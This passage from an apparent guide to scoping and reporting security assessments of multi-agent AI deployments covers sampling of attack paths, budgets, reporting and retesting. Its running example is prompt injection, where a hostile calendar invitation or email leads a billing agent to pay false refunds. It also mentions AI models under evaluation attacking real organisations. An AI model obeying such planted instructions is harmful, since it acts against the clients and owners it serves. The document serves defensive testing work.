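Source code can also save time. *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), an interview study, reports that code review during threat modelling helped practitioners decide what a penetration test should cover. If B's code shows that the refund tool can't accept an order number from another client, the testers can confirm that with a few attempts. But at 100 lines an hour, one person would need five days to read 4,000 lines, so reviewers should concentrate on permissions, tool code and the checks between agents.

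Having a working test copy can affect the length of an assessment even more than the code does. The five-day figure for fixed work is based on the owner already having a copy that the testers can adapt. For JobStreet, the owner's staff built the environment in two days and the supporting code in another two. B's copy would need at least two fictitious clients, four shared stores and substitutes for every outside service, so building it could easily take longer.

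The way testers send attacks to the copy also affects the rate. AIDX couldn't run its tests on JobStreet directly, so it gave the fictitious candidates to SEEK, which ran them and returned the results in files. This is adequate for a fixed set of tests, but a tester who adapts each attack to the previous reply would spend most of the day waiting. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), on a Malaysian customer service chatbot, also stresses that a programming interface is important for automated tests.

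Poor documentation mostly adds to the time needed to review each agent. If the assessors had to work out each agent's tools and permissions from its behaviour, they might need two days per agent instead of one. A would then take about 11 tester-days and B about 93. According to Tookitaki's case study, outside testers need consolidated documentation to write accurate tests.

Experience helps testers recognise promising attacks sooner, but knowledge of the particular business helps too. Fourtitude gave AIDX example prompts that reflected Malaysian culture, which made the tests more relevant and the work more efficient. B's owner could provide real complaints, with the names removed, so that the testers wouldn't have to invent plausible ones. Experienced testers don't always finish an assessment sooner, because they may find more faults, and each fault takes time to report and retest.

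Automation mainly reduces the time per path, and only for the part of the work that a program can do. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes a trial with Google in which agents tested chatbots at scale and significantly reduced the manual effort, though they made some errors. If automation halved the time on each of B's paths, the total would be 56 tester-days. The same change would save A only about one day, and A's owner might need that day to set up the program.

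Earlier results can shorten a later assessment, because the testers can reuse the map, the test copy and many of the attacks. Suppose that a year later B's owner adds one agent with three links and ten new tools that all six sources can reach. This would create 60 new paths, perhaps 15 of them high-risk. With two days of fixed work instead of five, testing the addition would take about 19 tester-days. This works only if the rest of B hasn't changed. A new model in all the agents would make the old attack results unreliable, although the map and the test copy would still be useful.

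### Why more testers don't always mean fewer weeks

Tester-days and calendar time need separate estimates. *Applying Software Defect Estimations* (2007), which describes a method for planning software tests, lists the number of staff, the combined staff-weeks and the calendar weeks separately. Dividing the staff-weeks by the number of staff gives the calendar weeks only if everyone can work throughout.

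Some of the work on B has to happen in sequence. Nobody can attack the test copy before it exists, and the final report has to wait for the last results. Suppose that 12 of the 84 days can't be divided among testers. With *n* testers, the assessment then takes

12 + 72 / *n* working days

| Testers | If all the work divides evenly | If 12 days can't be divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 |
| 3 | 28 | 36 |
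| 6 | 14 | 24 |
| 12 | 7 | 18 |

Doubling the number of testers from three to six saves 12 working days, but doubling it again to 12 saves only six more. Even a hundred testers would need at least 12 days.

The time saved is probably smaller, because every tester has to learn how B works. If that takes two days each, 12 testers spend 24 tester-days on it, compared with six for a team of three. They also have to tell one another which attacks worked, or several of them will spend time finding the same fault.

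Testers can also spoil one another's results by leaving hostile notes in a shared store. Separate copies of the deployment prevent this, but someone has to build and maintain them. The system may also limit how quickly anyone can test. If B's test copy accepts one attack a minute, 598 attempts take about ten hours, however many testers there are. Five of the 17 pilot cases had problems with access to the programming interface or with its speed.

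The client's experts are often just as scarce. In four of the pilot cases, the testers struggled to get enough time with them. If only one person at B can say whether an unusual refund broke the rules, questions for that person will pile up faster with 12 testers than with three.

Repairs add calendar time that testers don't control. Three testers might finish their attacks on B in six weeks, wait three weeks for the company to fix the billing agent, and then need two days to test it again. The testing firm wouldn't charge for the three weeks of repairs, but B's clients would still have to wait through them. Singapore's scheme allows for such delays by giving each application up to three months of technical testing.

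## Using a short assessment well

If B's owner can pay for only ten of the estimated 84 tester-days, most of the deployment will go untested. At the assumed rates, preparation takes five days and reporting another 1.3. That leaves 3.7 days to examine and attack eight agents with 240 source-to-tool paths.

The owner can almost double that time by having staff prepare the accounts and the test copy in advance. If this cuts the testers' preparation from five days to two, they have 6.7 days left.

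UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice for evaluators with little time from INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. They should first work out whose decision the results will inform and which results would change it. They should then start with light testing and go deeper where it reveals a possible problem. For example, if B's owner would delay the refund tool but not the calendar feature, testing whether a stranger can obtain a refund is more useful than testing whether a stranger can move an appointment.

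### Three ways to spend 3.7 days

| Choice | What fits into the time | What the testers can claim if they find no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Map everything | Just under four hours on each agent, with almost no attacks | Certain sources can't reach certain tools, or can do only limited harm through them |
| Test one high-risk chain | Two days reviewing two agents, then about 115 attempts | Attacks like these succeed less than 2.6 per cent of the time on this path |
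| Test random paths | About ten attempts on each of 24 paths | At most 26 of the 240 paths are faulty, if each test is decisive |

Mapping is the best choice if nobody knows how the agents connect. It can reveal routes like the one from calendar invitations to the billing agent. The owner can then close those routes before anyone exploits them. But a map doesn't show how often the billing agent would follow instructions in a hostile invitation.

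To find that out, the testers can attack that one chain, from the invitation to the appointment notes to the refund. At seven minutes per attempt, they can make about 115 attempts in the 1.7 days left after the review. This would give them the strongest evidence they can get about any single path in the time available, but almost no evidence about the other 239 paths.

Of the three, only a random sample supports an estimate for all 240 paths, though that estimate is weaker than most people would expect.

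### What 24 random paths can show

Financial auditors have the same problem, because they can't check every invoice. The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, lists three ways to choose what to check: all items, specific items, or a sample.

Suppose B's testers number the 240 paths, let a computer pick 24 at random, and find no fault in any of them. If *D* of the 240 paths are faulty, the chance that the sample avoids them all is

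C(240 − *D*, 24) / C(240, 24)

where C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 26 faulty paths, the chance is 5.5 per cent, and with 27 it is 4.9 per cent. At the 95 per cent level, a perfect result is therefore compatible with up to 26 faulty paths, or 11 per cent of the total.

Testing 48 paths instead of 24 would lower the limit to 13. If only one path were faulty, the testers would need to test 228 of the 240 to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

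All these figures assume that a test always exposes a faulty path. Ten attempts have a 95 per cent chance of exposing one only if attacks on that path succeed at least 26 per cent of the time. If each test had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a faulty path, finding no faults would be compatible with about 55 faulty paths.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for financial auditors, separates these two sources of error. Sampling risk comes from examining only some items and falls as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk remains even if the auditor examines everything, for example because the procedure can't reveal the error. An auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books won't discover debts that the company never recorded. Similarly, B's testers can attack every path on their list and still miss one that isn't on it.

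A program could remove the sampling risk for B. At 24 seconds per attempt, ten attempts on each of the 240 paths would take 16 hours. The nonsampling risk would remain, because the program might use only stock attacks that B's agents recognise.

The sample also has to be random in practice. An earlier version of the PCAOB rules explains that every item should have a chance of selection. If the test copy has no working calendar, the 40 paths that start with a calendar invitation cannot be selected, and the result applies to at most the other 200.

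Testers who can't test a path should at least report it, instead of dropping it or replacing it with an easier one. Fieldguide, a vendor of audit software, describes a stricter rule for some financial audits, under which the auditor counts an untested item as an error. If B's testers couldn't test three of their 24 paths, this rule would give an estimate of 30 faulty paths in the whole deployment. That is probably too harsh for B, where a path may be untestable only because a supplier was slow to create an account.

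### Choosing paths by risk

Testers usually find more faults when they choose the paths that look most dangerous. Suppose 12 of B's 240 paths are faulty, and nine of those are among the 60 high-risk ones. A random sample of 24 from all 240 paths would include 1.2 faulty paths on average, and would include none 27 per cent of the time. A random sample of 24 from the high-risk paths would include 3.6 on average, and would include none less than 1 per cent of the time.

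The disadvantage is that the result can't be extended to the rest of the deployment. Scaling up 3.6 faulty paths out of 24 would give an estimate of 36 in total, three times the true number. If the testers found no faults, they would still know nothing about the 180 ordinary paths, because none of those could have been selected.

For financial audits, Fieldguide recommends examining all the largest items, taking a random sample of the rest, and applying the sample's result only to the rest. B could do the same with a larger budget. With 3.7 days, the testers could spend half a day on each of the six paths to the refund tool, which would leave 48 minutes for each of about seven random others. Even if those seven all passed, about 80 of the remaining 234 paths could still be faulty, so the random part would be a waste of time.

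For B, the best plan is probably to spend about a day mapping the riskiest connections and the remaining time on the one or two paths that could do the most harm. A random sample makes more sense if a program can do most of the testing, or if the owner needs an estimate for the whole deployment.

Testers should write down the reasons for their choices before they start. The FRC found that audit firms often record too little about how they decided on their sample sizes. Without such a record, a reader can't tell whether the testers planned to test only email or ran out of time before they got to web chat.

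### What the design already shows

An assessor can see some dangerous conditions without running any attacks. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* and found that 98 per cent combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* attributes the review to independent researchers, but the security vendor Adversa AI leads the project. Adversa AI has published the method in its *AIRQ Introduction*. A series of AI programs collects public documents about each agent, writes a profile, calculates scores and checks them against the evidence. People review the flagged results and approve the final set.

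The 98 per cent figure comes from a yes-or-no check for the same three conditions that SRLabs says prompt injection needs to cause damage. An agent counts towards the 98 per cent if it meets all three, however good its defences are. Deployments A and B both meet them, as would almost any agent that answers customers' emails. An assessor could establish this from the inventory in minutes.

So the figure doesn't mean that anyone hijacked 98 agents. Neelou and colleagues claim that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production, which goes well beyond what their method can show. On the project's home page, Adversa AI acknowledges that the review is neither a penetration test nor a substitute for a buyer's own evaluation. The project chose the 100 agents to cover ten classes of product, not at random, and excluded agents that only chat, so 98 per cent is not an estimate for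 agents in general.

The review's overall score needs even more caution. A higher score is supposed to be better, and the formula is

*B* × (*A* × *D* / 7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

Here *A* is how exposed the agent is to attack, *B* is how much damage it could do, and *D* is the strength of its defences. Suppose two agents have no defences and an exposure of 5. The one with a damage score of 2 gets an overall score of 1, which the framework labels critical risk. The one with a damage score of 9 gets 4.5, which is labelled medium risk. The more dangerous agent gets the better rating because a higher damage score raises the overall score, so a buyer should look at the three parts separately.

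The review is more useful for showing the limits of reading documents. Only 17 per cent of the points it gave for defences had publicly verifiable evidence behind them. The other defences may work, but a reader of public documents can't tell. B's testers can test them, so they should read the design to learn which defences matter and then attack those. If B has a filter meant to stop customer records from leaving by email, they can check whether it blocks a marked record or only logs that it was sent.

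### What a clean result is worth

A brief assessment is a good way to find common, severe faults. A debugging mode left switched on or a billing agent with an administrator's password may take only an hour to find. Ten tester-days is also only about an eighth of the full estimate for B, and two testers can finish in a week or two, before the deployment changes much.

The danger lies in what people conclude when the testers find nothing. Suppose B's owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B has a serious fault, and that a ten-day assessment would find such a fault 40 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the chance of a serious fault is

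(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5 per cent

The owner has learned something, but not enough to justify giving the agents new permissions. If the assessment would have found the fault 90 per cent of the time, a clean result would reduce the chance that the fault is present to 9 per cent. The report of a less thorough assessment could look identical, unless the testers explain how hard they looked.

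Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has examined the agent, because agents that attract more research also have more known vulnerabilities. This advice is sensible for a vendor's public record, but too harsh for an agent that someone has just tested for ten days, as long as the reader knows what the testing covered.

### What the testers should write down

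Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports include the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. They also want auditors to list what they left out and why. An omission is less worrying if the auditors ran out of time than if the owner refused them access to the billing agent's logs.

For a short assessment of agents, the report should contain at least:

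- the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings of each agent, with the dates of testing
- the accounts, logs and code that the testers could use, and anything they asked for but didn't get
- the paths they tested, how they chose them, and the paths they didn't test
- the number of attempts and successes on each path, and whether the testers rewrote attacks that failed
- the changes that would make each result void

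The settings need particular care if B's agents run on an outside vendor's platform. Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring such products twice, once as the vendor ships them and once as the customer has configured them. The vendor's test report may describe a version with memory off and human approval on, while B uses the opposite settings.

If the testers spent their time on the chain from calendar invitations to refunds, their main conclusion might read:

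> Two testers made 115 attempts to obtain a refund through a calendar invitation, on a copy of the deployment with the same models and permissions as the live one. They could see every tool call and rewrote attacks that failed. No attempt succeeded. They did not attack the other 239 paths. This result no longer applies if the owner changes the model, the instructions or permissions of the scheduling or billing agent, or the store that connects them.

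The statement "The AI agents passed an independent security assessment" would be shorter and might please B's clients more, but they couldn't tell from it that the testers had attacked only one path.

The 30 client firms will probably see only a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish one with the auditor's statement that it is fair. For B, a fair summary must give the number of untested paths. The owner should also be able to correct factual errors in the draft. The testers should record any objections so that readers can see whether the owner pressed for a softer conclusion.

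### Signs that the time ran out

Serious findings on the last day are the clearest warning that more remain undiscovered. If the testers found one serious fault on each of the last three days, they would probably have found another the next day. The warning is weaker if a late finding came from an attack they had been building all week, since that may have been the last idea on their list. If the testers spent the last two days writing the report, the lack of findings on those days isn't reassuring.

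The owner can find other signs in the test logs, even without security expertise:

- An agent made no tool calls during the whole assessment, so nobody tested what it could do.
- The testers received working accounts on day six of ten.
- Most paths got only two or three attempts, or every attempt used the same wording.
- An attack partly worked, for example by making the agent look up another client's record, and nobody followed it up.
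- The testers recorded that an attack worked but didn't have time to find out why.
- The owner repaired a serious fault and nobody tested the repair.

Estimates of unseen faults can provide a similar warning, but a ten-day assessment often produces too few findings for them.

The testers may still have done everything they agreed to do, in which case the owner bought too little time. The best response is usually to pay for a few more days on the unfinished part while the testers still have their accounts and remember how B works. They would get less done in the same number of days next year because they would have to set everything up again.

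### When a result expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors list the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse when any of them changes. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new audit. For an agent deployment, the changes that matter most are fairly easy to name.

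| Change to B | What no longer holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model in every agent | All the attack results | Earlier attacks and some new ones, starting with the high-risk paths |
| A new tool for one agent | Claims about the harm that agent can do | Six new paths and the dangerous ones among 20 new ordered tool pairs |
| A new permission for an existing tool | The risk ranking of that tool's six paths | Those paths, with attacks that use the new permission |
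| A new untrusted source | The claim that the list of paths is complete | Up to 40 new paths |
| A second tenant class | Claims about separation between clients | 12 new combinations of store, reader class and owner class |

A change rarely makes everything out of date. A new model, for instance, doesn't affect the map of B or any refund limit that the payment system enforces. If testers record whether each result depends on the model or on ordinary code, they can skip a lot of work next time.

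To retest only what a change affects, the testers can:

1. Compare the current settings with the ones in the last report.
2. Trace which sources can reach the part that changed, and which tools it can reach.
3. Mark every earlier result that depends on that part as out of date.
4. Rerun the attacks that worked or came close to working on those paths.
5. Write some new attacks for them, since the change may have created a new weakness.
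6. Rerun a few attacks on paths that the change should not have affected.

The last step is a check on the other five. If a supposedly unchanged agent now behaves differently, the testers have misunderstood what the change did and need to widen the retest.

Old faults need retesting as well as old successes. Suppose an email that used to make the billing agent pay a false refund stops working after a model update. The refund tool still doesn't check the order number, so a different email may work. The owner should keep the fault on the list until someone repairs the tool.

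The owner may not know when a supplier updates a model or rewrites a tool's description, or when an administrator grants a permission. A program that compares B's settings with the last report every night would catch most of these changes, but not an unannounced update to the model. Rerunning a small set of old attacks each week might reveal such an update if the agents start to respond differently.

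### Four short tests or one long one

With 40 tester-days a year, B's owner could pay for one long assessment or four ten-day ones. The short ones lose some time to repeated preparation and reporting. At the assumed rates, the long assessment leaves about 30 days for examination and attacks. The four short ones leave about 24 days in total if preparation takes five days the first time and two days each time after that, but only about 15 if new testers start from nothing each time.

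In return, the owner finds new faults sooner. A fault that appears just after an annual assessment can go unnoticed for a year, while quarterly assessments could reveal it within three months. For a deployment that gets a new model or several new tools every few months, this is probably worth six days of testing. In slides about its own AI security product, Cisco (2025) claims that testing one model by hand takes seven to 15 weeks and should be repeated after each modification. Cisco has an interest in making manual testing look slow, but if its figure is roughly right for some systems, the model could change before the testers finish.

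A long assessment is better when the deployment hardly changes or when an attack takes weeks to develop. A tester who needs 15 days to turn a false calendar entry into control of the billing agent can't do it in a 10-day assessment. They might do it over two assessments with good notes, if nobody has changed the billing agent in between.

Successive short tests also have to cover different paths. If the testers attack the same 24 paths every quarter, they will never test the other 216, but covering all 240 at 24 new paths a quarter takes ten quarters. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the few most dangerous paths every time and spend the remaining days on new ones.

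Several short tests can be combined into one large sample only if the deployment hasn't changed between them. If B had not changed all year, four clean random samples of 24 different paths would support an upper limit of five faulty paths, again assuming decisive tests. But if a deployment never changes, its owner has little reason to split the assessment into four.

Neelou and colleagues recommend a new assessment after every major release and at least once a quarter. They base that interval on how quickly products and known vulnerabilities change, not on an experiment comparing intervals. Brundage and colleagues match the interval to what the auditor is checking. A company's governance might need a review once or twice a year, each new release should get its own review, and programs can monitor settings continuously. For B, this could mean a yearly management audit, a short assessment after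 each major change, and the nightly comparison of settings.

*The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) proposes continuous independent testing for security products too, because AI agents are making it faster to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Liles adds that researchers still need to find out which kinds of continuous testing work and what they cost to maintain.

### If the test itself was faulty

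Misconfigured evaluation environments have let AI models attack real organisations and can also produce false results. Suppose B's testers discover in March that their test system had been discarding calendar invitations since November. The scheduling agent saw none of the 115 hostile invitations in B's December assessment, so the clean result is no evidence that it can resist them. B's owner will find out only if the testing firm can work out which clients the fault affects and has a duty to tell them.

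A columnist in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes three contract terms for this situation:

- The testing firm keeps a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its network access, the targets, the model and safeguard settings, and where the evidence is stored.
- The firm notifies the client if it finds a serious fault in any environment that the client's runs used, even if the fault came to light in another client's test.
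- The client can ask the firm to check all of its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

Ordinary contracts often require a tester to notify a client only when something goes wrong in that client's own engagement, such as when the tester exposes the client's data. That isn't enough when many clients share a test system. Several customers of the testing firm Irregular disclosed incidents that the firm traced to a problem in a single evaluation scenario.

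The columnist wants to limit the duty to serious faults in systems the client's runs used, so that the firm doesn't have to report every minor bug to everyone. A useful notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any contact with outside networks, and what the firm still doesn't know.

These proposals mainly concern tests that escape into real systems, but they work just as well for false results. B's owner could add a fourth term requiring the firm to repeat the affected tests at its own expense. A small firm might refuse or raise its price, in which case the owner could settle for the record and the notice, which cost the firm much less.

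The record has to last as long as people rely on the results. If the testing firm deletes its logs after 90 days and finds the fault in the fourth month, nobody can tell whether the 115 invitations arrived.
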